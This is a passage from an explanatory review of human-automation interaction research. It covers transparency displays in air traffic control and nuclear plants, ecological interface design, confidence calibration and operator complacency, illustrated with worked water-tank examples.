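A second success comes from air traffic control. Controllers see their traffic from above on radar, without a picture of altitude. If an automated aid advises an aircraft to climb to avoid another, the radar picture doesn't make it obvious that the climb may lead into a third. In doctoral research in Singapore, Fitri Trapsilawati tested a vertical situation display as a remedy. It showed the aircraft from the side, with altitude on one axis, and the path of the recommended manoeuvre.

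Wickens (2021), in the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, combined two of these experiments. The 48 participants all had some air traffic control experience, and half had the vertical display. The aid gave correct advice for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would cause a second conflict. Wickens compared how often participants resolved conflicts without letting aircraft come too close, which they could not do on a failure trial by simply following the advice.

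On the first failure, participants who had only radar did markedly worse than with correct advice, while those with the vertical display lost much less. Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, reported that the display offset the performance loss by 30%. The display helped only a little on routine traffic, so its main benefit in this study was in handling wrong advice, the reverse of the pattern with the Recommender. An earlier paper, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, reported benefits for both novice and professional controllers.

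Each participant can have only one first failure, so this comparison depends on about 24 decisions per group. Wickens attributes the benefit to better situation awareness, which the experimenters measured by asking about details such as the relative altitude of an aircraft. Participants with the vertical display answered more accurately, but the improvement was larger with the perfectly reliable aid than with the imperfect one, so it does not match the benefit on failure trials very well.

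Whether this experiment tested transparency is also debatable. The vertical display gives controllers a better view of the traffic, which would be useful even without the aid, but it does not explain how the aid chose its advice. Wickens defines transparency broadly enough to include a clear picture of the raw data that the automation processes. Under a narrower definition, the experiment shows the value of giving operators a good instrument of their own.

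In a third experiment, Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy through a city while an agent suggested changes of route. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also gave the age of the fog report, most of this benefit disappeared, and participants no longer accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than they did without a reason. The age of a report is relevant, but an operator who knows that a fog report is an hour old still has to guess whether the fog is there. Wright and colleagues thought that the extra detail had made the situation more ambiguous.

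### What could explain the difference

Rejection of bad advice improved both in Mercado's experiment, where the agent was wrong on three missions in eight and participants had good reason to check it, and in Trapsilawati's, where participants had never seen their aid fail. How often the advice was wrong therefore does not explain why rejection improved in some experiments and not in others.

Uncertainty information is a more plausible explanation, and Bhaskara credits it with encouraging Mercado's participants to question the agent. The Recommender's high display gives no such information, so a wrong score looks as certain as a right one. But uncertainty information cannot be the whole explanation, because Mercado's participants had already improved by 12 percentage points when they saw the agent's reasoning without it, and the vertical display conveyed no uncertainty either.

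A more promising explanation is that, in both successful cases, the display stayed accurate when the advice was wrong. Bhaskara notes that the information supporting Mercado's agent was always correct. The agent's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, and the participants received such messages themselves. They could rely on the display and focus on checking whether the plan fitted what they knew. Similarly, the vertical display could show the other aircraft in its true position while the aid recommended a climb towards it.

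When the Recommender overlooks a storm, its graph repeats the mistake, and the missing symbol is the only sign that the advice is wrong. Operators who glance at the graph will probably notice the bars and the green outline first and become more confident in a wrong answer.

The vertical display also shows the error and its consequence together. If the recommended path runs into another aircraft, the controller does not have to work out whether the error matters. A Recommender user who notices a missing storm symbol still has to calculate its consequence.

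This explanation comes from comparing experiments after the fact, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success. Experimenters could test it by changing only how the Recommender fails. On some missions it would calculate and display the scores correctly but recommend the wrong vehicle, and on others the graph would be faulty. If high transparency raised the correct rejection rate only on missions with a correct graph, the accuracy of the display would be the likely reason. If the rate stayed at about two thirds on both kinds of mission, it would be more likely that operators check too little or misjudge what they find.

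## Detecting failures in process plants

The controllers in a power station or refinery constantly make small corrections without the operator's approval. The operator has to notice when these corrections are no longer normal, without the prompt to check that a decision aid provides when it gives advice and waits for a response.

### How a controller hides a leak

Some figures for the water tank show how much a controller can hide. The tank has a floor area of one square metre, so each centimetre of depth holds 10 litres. The feed valve lets in 1 litre per minute for each per cent that it is open, up to 100, and the rest of the plant draws 40 litres per minute. With the valve at 40%, the level stays at its two-metre target. In general:

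change in stored water per minute = feed − draw − leak

The controller settles only when the level is steady at two metres again, which requires the feed to equal the draw plus the leak. It therefore opens the valve by another 10 percentage points to offset a leak of 10 litres per minute.

Suppose a leak starts and grows by 1 litre per minute every minute. A plain display shows only the level, while a transparent one also shows the valve position and an estimate of when the valve will reach its limit.

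| Minutes since leak began | Leak (litres/min) | Level | Valve | Estimated time to valve limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 m | 40% | None |
| 10 | 10 | 2.00 m | 50% | 50 min |
| 20 | 20 | 2.00 m | 60% | 40 min |
| 40 | 40 | 2.00 m | 80% | 20 min |
| 60 | 60 | 2.00 m | 100% | At limit |
| 70 | 70 | 1.95 m | 100% | At limit |
| 80 | 80 | 1.80 m | 100% | At limit |

The plain display looks normal for an hour. The level then falls slowly at first, because the shortfall starts from zero. If the low-level alarm sounds at 1.80 metres, the operator learns of the leak at minute 80, when the leak is draining twice as much water as the plant is using. If the transparent display marked the valve's normal range of 35% to 45%, the operator could see the valve leave that range after five minutes. An operator who noticed this at minute 20 would have an hour to act before the alarm sounded.

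However, the valve position does not identify the fault. A valve at 60% with a steady level could mean that there is a leak, the plant is using more water, or debris has partly blocked the valve. Flow meters on the feed and the draw would distinguish these cases. With a leak, the feed meter reads 60 and the draw meter reads 40. If the plant is using more water, both read 60, and if the valve is partly blocked, both read 40.

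Designers can also confuse these quantities. *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* (2005) took distinctions from control theory and found that automation displays in some nuclear plants did not make them. A similar mistake at the tank would be to label the controller's command to the valve as "valve position". If the valve jammed, the display would still show it moving.

Masking is harder to spot when one controller manages many valves. Refineries use model-based predictive controllers, which regulate and optimise large sections of a process together. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues studied how operators work with these controllers (2002 paper, included in Johnsen, 2011, *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, the proceedings of a Norwegian human factors meeting). The operators' displays were tables of numbers spread over several pages, and the researchers concluded that these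 gave poor support for monitoring and diagnosis. An operator could spot an odd valve position only by opening the right page and knowing what the number should have been.

### Two experiments with component-level automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Two of the experiments made small, local automatic devices more visible. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) explain what these devices do in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the current situation. Limitations keep operating values within preset bounds, and protections do the same for values critical to safety. Programs switch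 groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

An operator who cannot see these devices may misread the plant. If a pump does not start, for example, it could be broken or an interlock could be blocking it, and these situations need different responses.

According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the transparent interfaces showed automatic activity next to the components on the process displays. The interfaces also had dedicated displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and verbal messages about what the automation was doing. In the first experiment, the messages included which equipment had failed but not why. The second experiment also tested messages that included the reason.

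In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the plant. The table shows how transparency affected the crews in each case.

| Measure | Component-level automation | Automated start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Checks of system information | Improved | Reduced |
| Achievement of operating goals | Better | No difference |
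| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in one experiment, better in the other | No difference |

Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded the direction of these effects but not their size, so a "faster" response could mean a few seconds or several minutes. The situation awareness results are also hard to compare, because operators rated their own awareness in the component-level experiments, while the start-up experiment used a different measure. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that self-ratings may measure confidence more than awareness.

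The first experiment may be weaker evidence than the table suggests. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that both component-level experiments appeared to confirm the benefits of transparency. But Skjerve and colleagues had probably described the same two experiments in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002). Their experiments also took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, with licensed operators, a full-scale simulator and an interface that added graphical and verbal feedback. Operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction.

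Skjerve and colleagues found no clear effect of the interface on the joint performance of operators and automation in their first experiment. They did learn specific things to change in the design, and they found a clear effect in their second experiment. If these are the same experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson analysed, the benefit in the first one appeared only in their reanalysis, perhaps because they looked at several aspects of performance separately. The second experiment is still good evidence that professional operators can handle automation malfunctions better with a well-designed transparent interface. It is less clear which feature helped, because messages explaining why equipment had failed were introduced in the same experiment that found the clear benefit.

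### An automated plant start-up

The third experiment, in 2009, involved much more ambitious automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe an agent that carried out the procedure for bringing a reactor from a cold start to 50% power. It also did some basic monitoring for process deviations while the plant was running normally. When the agent met a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state. The operators then had to resolve the problem and press "Continue".

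Jamieson presented the displays in a talk in Johnsen's proceedings. One used a set of circles to show what the agent had done and what it planned to do to reach its goal. A more detailed panel listed the steps of the current activity, along with any alarms. Another display divided the start-up procedure into sectors to show overall progress.

The operators generally liked this design. They thought it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, but they wanted more control and were unsure what to do when the agent paused. Jamieson also reported that the displays increased trust in the automation. Detection still got worse, so operators' approval of a display is poor evidence that it helps them find faults.

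The operators did not report a higher workload, although operators with too much to do normally would. This result does not fit van de Merwe and colleagues' explanation that the operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at once. The operators may have kept their effort constant by checking less, which would explain the drop in verification. Skraaning and colleagues cited this experiment in 2020 as a demonstration that transparency can overload and distract operators, but it provides stronger evidence of distraction than of overload.

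Separate displays are not a complete explanation either, because the component-level experiments also included dedicated displays. But those experiments also put information next to the components, where operators would see it while watching the process.

The content of the start-up displays may have mattered more. They showed the agent's progress through a procedure, and a step can be complete while the equipment it started is going wrong. At the tank, "Fill to two metres: done" would remain true throughout the first hour of the leak. The operator could detect the problem from an indicator beside the valve, but not from a list of completed steps.

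The agent also gave operators a reason to stop looking, because it monitored the process itself and paused when it found a problem. More trust and fewer checks are consistent with operators leaving some of the monitoring to it.

The displays may not have caused the drop in detection. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a comparison between crews with and without the dedicated displays, but Jamieson, in a talk, reported the drop from a comparison of performance with and without the agent. If Jamieson's description is right, the agent could be responsible. The experiment also varied staffing across several reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant.

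The crews seem to have missed some deviations while following the overall process reasonably well. Jamieson and Skraaning investigated a possible explanation, that the agent left operators with no idea what was going on. They used performance data, video, interviews and the judgement of process experts to identify 17 probable cases in which a crew had lost track of the process, against 127 in which it had not. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

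Skraaning and Jamieson concluded from the three experiments that transparency is a potentially powerful remedy for hidden automation at the component level, but they warn designers not to assume that it will work for agents. A clearer test would compare the same agent with no dedicated displays, with separate displays, and with the same information on the process displays. Licensed crews are scarce, though, and Skraaning's more recent programme at Halden uses a smaller simulator and tests operators one at a time. Its scenarios include automation that hides process failures and automatic systems that work against each other, and one of its aims is to find ways to help operators cope.

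### Ecological interface design

Another approach is to show the operator more about the plant and less about the automation. Ecological interface design shows the physical laws and limits that govern a process as graphics, so that a fault appears as a broken relationship between process variables. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that conventional designers ask what information operators will need for the events they expect, whereas ecological designers analyse how the plant works, because its physical constraints apply whatever the event.

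The main constraint on the tank is that water cannot appear or vanish. An ecological display might show the feed and the draw as two bars, with a line joining their ends. When the bars are equal, the line is flat and the level should be steady. Twenty minutes into the leak, the feed is 60 litres per minute and the draw is 40, so the line slopes to show that the level should be rising by 2 centimetres per minute, but it is not rising. The operator can see that 20 litres per minute are being lost, even if the designer never thought about leaks.

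The graphic also saves the operator a calculation. An operator using a conventional mimic diagram, a schematic of pipes and valves with readings beside them, could calculate the same imbalance from those readings, but would first have to suspect it.

Lau and colleagues tested ecological displays with six crews from a working boiling-water reactor, using a simulator of the same plant. They had designed the displays only for the secondary side, which includes the turbine, so they scored only the operator responsible for that side. Each crew used three types of display: computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with extra graphics and small trend charts, and the ecological displays. The alarms were the same throughout.

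The crews had about seven hours of training and then worked through six scenarios. The plant's procedures covered the disturbance in three of them, and in the other three the operators had to reason out a response. The first alarm came 5 to 10 minutes into each scenario, but an attentive operator could find signs of trouble before then. The scenario continued for about half an hour after the alarm. An expert observer awarded points for actions that process experts had listed in advance.

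The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Elsewhere the differences were negligible, and display type had no significant overall effect (p = 0.41). The interaction between display type, scenario type and phase was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

This benefit is encouraging because it appeared where operators have neither an alarm nor a procedure to help them. The displays probably performed similarly for familiar faults because designers of conventional displays had already provided the information those faults require. Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help operators resolve unfamiliar problems as well as notice them, but they found no such benefit after the alarm.

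The evidence is also thin. Six crews each tried every combination of three displays and two scenario types once, so the important comparison depends on six scores per display. The scores measured how closely operators followed the experts' ideal response, which is broader than fault detection. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores statistically for workload to isolate the displays' support for problem-solving, so the published result does not show how much better the operators' unadjusted performance was.

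Other research gives the study some support. Lau and colleagues cite many laboratory experiments in which ecological displays improved performance. They also cite an earlier study by Jamieson with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator, whose results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. Earlier work on power generation had mostly used students or compared ways of arranging ecological displays, so it could not show whether these displays were better than conventional ones.

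### When the sensor is wrong

An ecological display depends on the plant's sensors, though not on the automation's reasoning, so a bad reading can create a false imbalance or hide a real one. The tank example shows how different faults can produce similar displays. In every case below, the plant is drawing 40 litres per minute, the draw meter is correct and the displayed level is steady at about two metres.

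| Actual situation | Valve | Feed reading (litres/min) | What the balance suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 20 litres/min | 60% | 60 | Water is escaping |
| Feed meter reads 20 too high | 40% | 60 | Water is escaping |
| Leak of 60 litres/min | 100% | 100 | Water is escaping fast |
| Level sensor stuck just below target | 100% | 100 | Water is escaping fast |
| Level sensor stuck just above target | 0% | 0 | Water is coming from nowhere |

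In the last row, the controller has shut the valve because the level appears slightly too high. The real level is falling by 4 centimetres per minute, and a full tank would empty in 50 minutes. The ecological display shows no water entering, 40 litres per minute leaving and a constant level. These readings cannot all be right. The operator may not know at once which sensor has failed but has good reason to send someone to look at the tank.

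An operator who considers only the flows and the level could mistake the faulty feed meter for a small leak. The valve position lets the operator tell them apart, because a valve at 40% should not be passing 60 litres per minute. This is a reason to show the automation and the process together.

Even that does not help when the level sensor is stuck just below target. The controller opens the valve fully, but the displayed level does not rise, so the readings are the same as for a large leak. The tank is actually filling by 6 centimetres per minute and will overflow. An operator who believed the display might open a reserve supply to offset the supposed leak and make the tank overflow sooner.

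If the plant has no meter on the draw, a designer might calculate the draw from the feed and the change in level to complete the graphic. This calculation assumes that no water is escaping, so the display cannot reveal a leak. During the 20-litre leak, the feed is 60 and the level is steady, so the calculated draw is also 60, the bars match and the line is flat. Operators may find this more reassuring than a gap where the draw should be. Designers should at least make calculated values look different from measured ones.

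Redundant measurements are the main answer to these problems. If the tank has two level sensors and they disagree, the balance can help the operator decide which to believe. If one sensor reads a steady 2.01 metres while the other falls by 4 centimetres per minute, and the flow meters show no inflow and an outflow of 40 litres per minute, the falling reading is almost certainly correct. This works only if the sensors do not share a weakness. Two sensors connected to the tank through the same blocked pipe could agree and both be wrong.

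The argument that redundancy helps operators detect sensor faults is based more on physics than on the experiments described here. Lau and colleagues did not separate sensor failures from other disturbances in their comparison, so their results do not show how well operators can use an ecological display to catch a bad sensor. Automation can also use the extra readings. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that the 737 MAX's hidden flight control function might have been safe if it had required consistent input from several sensors before acting.

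## Showing confidence and reliability

An interface can also show how likely the automation is to be wrong. For example, a warning that a tank's level reading is doubtful might prompt someone to check the tank.

Overall reliability is one figure for everything the automation produces, such as "this diagnostic aid is right 90% of the time". Reliability by context describes when errors are more likely, for example that the level sensor reads high when the water foams. Confidence is an estimate for a single output, such as "60% sure that the pump has failed". Overall reliability can help an operator decide how much checking an aid needs in general, but not which recommendations to check.

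### Overall reliability and reliability by context

Experimenters often describe reliability vaguely, telling participants only that an aid is reliable but not perfect. In *Providing different levels of accuracy about the reliability of automation* (2022), Avril tested whether precision matters. Participants supervised an automated task and performed better when given specific percentages. Avril concluded that accurate reliability information can make automation bias less frequent.

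A single reliability percentage can hide large differences between conditions. If a fifth of days are stormy, an aid that is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 58% of the time in storms is right 90% of the time overall. An operator who knows only the overall figure will check the aid too little in storms and perhaps too much in clear weather.

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) examined how variation in reliability across contexts affects failure detection and where people look. According to Avril, earlier research showed that context information can help operators adjust their behaviour.

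In a companion experiment by the same two researchers, published in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004), participants received no context information. The experiment shows the problem that this information would have to solve. The 24 participants each did three tasks at once for two hours. One was to watch a set of gauges, which the automation normally reset when they showed an abnormal value. If the automation failed to reset a gauge, the participant had ten seconds to do it.

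Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the automation corrected 87.5% of them in every block, leaving two failures per block. For another, it corrected 56.25% in every block, leaving seven. For the other two groups, it alternated between these levels from block to block.

Participants with constantly reliable automation caught the smallest share of failures. Those with alternating automation did better even in the blocks where their automation was equally reliable, so the rarity of failures within a block does not explain the difference. Eye tracking showed that the group with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often, although the difference narrowed after the first three blocks. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, but with six people in each group, the test had little power to detect a difference.

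Participants whose automation was unreliable at times seem to have kept watching it when it was reliable. Accurate context information would let them relax during reliable periods and save their attention for unreliable ones, but they could then miss more of the failures that occur in reliable periods. For example, a tank operator who knows that foam upsets the level sensor will watch the sensor when the tank foams, but may be looking elsewhere if it sticks when there is no foam.

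### Calibration

A confidence value is calibrated if it matches how often the aid turns out to be right. Nine in ten of the recommendations with 90% confidence should be correct, and six in ten of those with 60% confidence. In general:

P(recommendation is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose a calibrated aid makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options. Fifty have 90% confidence and include 5 errors. The other fifty have 60% confidence and include 20 errors, so the aid is right 75% of the time. The operator has time to check only half the recommendations. For simplicity, assume a check always reveals the right answer.

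| Operator's strategy | Errors rejected (of 25) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 75 |
| Check 50 at random | 12.5 on average | 87.5 |
| Check the 50 with 60% confidence | 20 | 95 |
| Reject those 50 without checking | 20 | 65 |

The confidence values let operators find more of the errors with the same amount of checking. They do not justify rejecting a recommendation without checking it, because one with 60% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong.

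All five errors that remain under the best strategy have 90% confidence, and their number can grow without warning. Suppose the aid's weather feed stops reporting storms. The aid calculates its confidence from the data it has, so unreported storms do not lower it. If 20 of the 25 errors now have 90% confidence and only 5 have 60%, an operator who checks the low-confidence half catches 5 errors and makes 80 correct decisions, which is worse than checking at random. The display looks the same as before, so the operator could discover the problem only by comparing confidence with results over many recommendations.

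Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. An aid that is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" beside every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but the operator cannot tell from the scores which recommendations to check.

### Confidence beside the Recommender's advice

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues added calibrated confidence labels to the Recommender. Each of their 131 students completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency display. For 67 students, every recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched how often the advice was correct. The other 64 students saw no labels. Each block of 100 missions had the same mix of correct and wrong advice as the worked example.

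High transparency raised the correct acceptance rate from 86% to 91% and sensitivity (d′) from 1.81 to 2.15, and participants made correct decisions about a second faster. The correct rejection rate was 72% with the low-transparency display and 73% with the high-transparency one, which is consistent with the group's other experiments. The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on either rate, or on speed, workload or trust.

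The labels did affect participants' decisions. When advice was labelled "highly confident", participants accepted 91% of correct recommendations and rejected 64% of wrong ones. With "somewhat confident" advice, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. They also decided faster with the "highly confident" label, in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. That label made them more willing to agree (c was −0.53, against −0.23), but hardly changed their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Since the two labels were equally common, their effects roughly cancelled out.

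Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that confidence labels and high transparency worked better together than separately. They had thought they might, because a "somewhat confident" label could prompt people to study the Recommender's graph.

Based on the published rates, participants with labels accepted roughly seven wrong recommendations per 100 missions. About five of those were labeled "somewhat confident", so participants missed most of these errors despite the lower-confidence label. On "highly confident" missions, participants chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every recommendation, because their checking led them to reject a few more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

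### Instructions and displayed confidence at sea

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested two kinds of disclosure in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). Students steered a simulated ship on course to meet another, and an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or hold course. The "rules of the road" they had learned favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

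In the first experiment, 72 students each had 40 encounters, of which 32 required a turn. Caskade gave the right direction in 28 of those. Its advice had been based only on safety and efficiency in an earlier study, but the new version also took the rules of the road into account, and participants knew this from their instructions. They accepted 61% of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues reasoned that people were more willing to break a rule when they knew that the aid had taken it into account. Participants also accepted fewer wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85%.

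This is encouraging but weak evidence for instructions. The researchers changed the algorithm and the instructions together, and the comparison group came from a different study. The size of the improvement is also in doubt, because elsewhere the paper gives the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 63%, which would mean no improvement. The new participants accepted correct advice to turn only slightly more often than wrong advice (72% against 68%), so even with the instructions they could not tell the two apart.

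In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. Caskade was now correct on 24 of the 32 turns. It made more errors in difficult encounters, where turning left or right would leave similar distances between the ships.

| Encounters | Displayed confidence | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
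| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

These percentages put the encounters in the right order but were poorly calibrated. Caskade was right in all the easy encounters and 58% of the difficult ones, yet its displayed confidence never exceeded 80% even in the easy ones. Checking every recommendation below 75% would have covered all eight errors, but participants would have had to learn that threshold from experience.

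Displaying confidence made no significant difference. Participants who saw it accepted 75% of advice to turn, compared with 72% for those who did not. They also accepted more of the wrong recommendations (61% compared with 51%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. With only eight errors per person, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The results on wrong advice are also hard to interpret because participants who followed it stayed farther from the other ship, passing at 56 to 58 pixels on average, compared with about 21 for those who rejected it. The experimenters had defined the best turn by combining safety, efficiency and the rules, so "wrong" advice may not always have been more dangerous, and a higher correct rejection rate would not necessarily have meant safer sailing.

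### Possible reasons for the weak results

Caskade's confidence display may have failed because it conveyed too little, since its percentages covered a range of 15 points while its actual accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. That does not explain the Recommender result, because 60% and 90% are clearly different and participants responded to the difference. More precise figures have not reliably helped either. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people used an aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a strength rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage, and no format improved people's use of it.

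The difference in accuracy between high- and low-confidence advice may matter more than how confidence is displayed. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with in-flight icing were less prone to automation bias when they saw the aid's changing confidence instead of its overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant rejecting some correct advice. The same strategy with the Recommender would have made people wrong on 60% of "somewhat confident" missions, so those participants could benefit from the label only by finding the errors themselves.

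Showing confidence may also fail to help because operators have no evidence to check. A participant steering past Caskade's other ship could watch both ships move but could not inspect the aid's calculation. Recommender users with the high display could see the calculation, but confidence did not help them either, so the lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

Operators can't detect some automation errors by checking the raw data. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked participants to decide whether a school should close based on a six-inch snow threshold. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data behind them. In the first experiment (208 participants), errors came from unpredictable weather, so the raw data agreed with the wrong forecast. In the second (163 participants),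 errors came from faulty calculations, which the raw data could expose. Across both experiments, Short found a trend for transparency to help most when forecasts were less reliable.

When the weather itself is unpredictable, a confidence value can still improve a decision, even though it cannot help anyone catch a mistake because the forecast may be the best available. If the forecast is five inches of snow, give or take two, a head teacher may sensibly close the school because the forecast could easily be wrong by enough to matter. If it is one inch, give or take two, the same uncertainty makes no difference to the decision.

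People may also rely less on an aid when it shows low confidence, even if it still outperforms them. Participants in Pharmer and colleagues' experiment accepted 81% of Caskade's advice in easy encounters, 73% in moderate ones and 64% in difficult ones, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more in difficult encounters. The researchers suggest that participants lost trust in Caskade in difficult encounters because they noticed its errors, and perhaps overestimated their own judgement. If someone steering alone would be right half the time in such encounters, they should still accept advice that is right 58% of the time. But the experiment had no unaided condition, so it cannot show whether relying less on Caskade was a mistake.

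Participants had good reason to rely less on the Recommender's low-confidence advice. They had chosen correctly on about 83% of practice missions without the aid, which made them more accurate than its "somewhat confident" advice but less accurate than its "highly confident" advice. An operator therefore needs to know how the aid's accuracy compares with their own on the same kind of case, which a confidence value alone does not show. People can also rely too little on highly reliable advice, as Short found with forecasts.

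Another explanation is that the participants had enough time to check everything. Recommender users had 25 seconds per mission and took about 11, so they did not need to choose which recommendations to check, unlike the operator in the worked example. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that showing confidence may be more useful when operators have other work to do. They note that participants had a second task in the experiments where graded alarms (such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") outperformed on-off alarms. Drivers can also do something else while a car drives itself, and some uncertainty displays in cars have shown benefits.

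Naming the uncertain input may also help operators more than giving an overall confidence label. Mercado and colleagues' display, which did help people reject wrong advice, named an uncertain input, such as fog. "Somewhat confident" doesn't identify the input, so an operator who takes it seriously still has to search the whole calculation. Being able to check the doubtful input probably matters too, and participants in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment could not do so. Experimenters could separate these effects by giving one group of Recommender users the label "somewhat confident" and another the label "somewhat confident: storm data may be incomplete", with the map available to both.

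## Complacency and the decision to check

Most operators cannot check everything their automation does, because they have other work. They have to decide, usually without much thought, how often to interrupt that work to check the automation. Complacency is the mistake of checking too rarely.

### Missing failures when busy

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at detecting failures. Its 40 participants used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low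 every ten minutes.

While monitoring the automation, participants also had to manage steering and fuel. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. They could evidently read the display well enough, but attended to it less when they had other tasks.

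The single-task result does not refute Bainbridge's claim that people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were common. In Bagheri and Jamieson's later experiment of the same kind, the automation missed at least two malfunctions in every ten minutes.

Real automation may fail far less often than the several times an hour used in some experiments. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use and whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Someone who supervised such a system for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career would have less than a 1% chance of ever seeing it fail. Critics could reasonably doubt that results from those experiments apply to that person.

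Molloy and Parasuraman answered the objection in a 1996 study in which the automation failed only once in a session. Many participants who had other tasks to do still missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. One failure in half an hour is still frequent for a power station, but the result suggests that frequent failures did not create the effect. Experiments with many failures may even understate complacency, because each failure prompts participants to keep looking.

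Wickens describes another experiment with a single failure. Participants guided a simulated robotic arm past hazards while watching three camera views. Some steered along a guidance line, and others had an autopilot that followed it. The line was correct through several hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh trial, the line was based on the wrong coordinates and led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot group handled this worse than the group that steered manually, although the camera views presumably gave both groups a chance to see that the arm was heading for the table.

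### When a check is worth its cost

Whether an operator should have checked depends on what the check could have saved. A simple rule is to check when:

P(error) × P(catching it) × loss > cost of checking

P(error) is the chance that the automation is wrong, P(catching it) is the chance that a check reveals an existing error, and the loss is what the operator avoids by catching the error. The loss and the cost must be in the same units.

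Suppose the diagnostic aid at the water tank recommends a repair. Acting on wrong advice wastes 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. Checking the advice takes 60 seconds and catches 60% of errors. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 1,200 = 72 seconds, slightly more than it takes. At an error rate of 1%, the average saving falls to about 7 seconds, so checking is no longer worth the time.

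At the 1% error rate, the operator would make about 167 checks for each error caught, spending nearly three hours to save 20 minutes. It therefore makes sense to accept everything without checking, even though the operator will miss every error. A researcher who measured complacency by counting missed failures would wrongly call this operator completely complacent.

Even at a 1% error rate, checking saves time on average if wrong advice would waste more than about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The same calculation applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time.

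The rule explains why Parasuraman and colleagues' effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. The main drawback of checking is that the operator neglects other work, so with no other work even a small chance of failure justifies a check. The rule explains the difference between constant and alternating reliability less well. Constantly unreliable automation fails more often than automation that is unreliable half the time, so under this rule operators should check it more, but they did not. This may be because checking alternating automation also shows operators whether it is currently reliable, and the rule leaves out the value of learning this. When reliability never changes, operators have little left to learn after the first twenty minutes.

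### How transparency changes the calculation

A transparent display can make checking quicker and more effective. It can also make the operator trust the aid more, which lowers the operator's estimate of P(error). In the table, the transparent display at the tank cuts the time for a check to 6 seconds and normally raises the chance of catching an error to 80%, while the loss remains 1,200 seconds.

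| Situation | Actual error rate | Error rate the operator assumes | Average saving per check | Cost of a check | Should check? | Does check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display, unreliable aid | 10% | 10% | 72 s | 60 s | Yes | Yes |
| Plain display, reliable aid | 1% | 1% | 7.2 s | 60 s | No | No |
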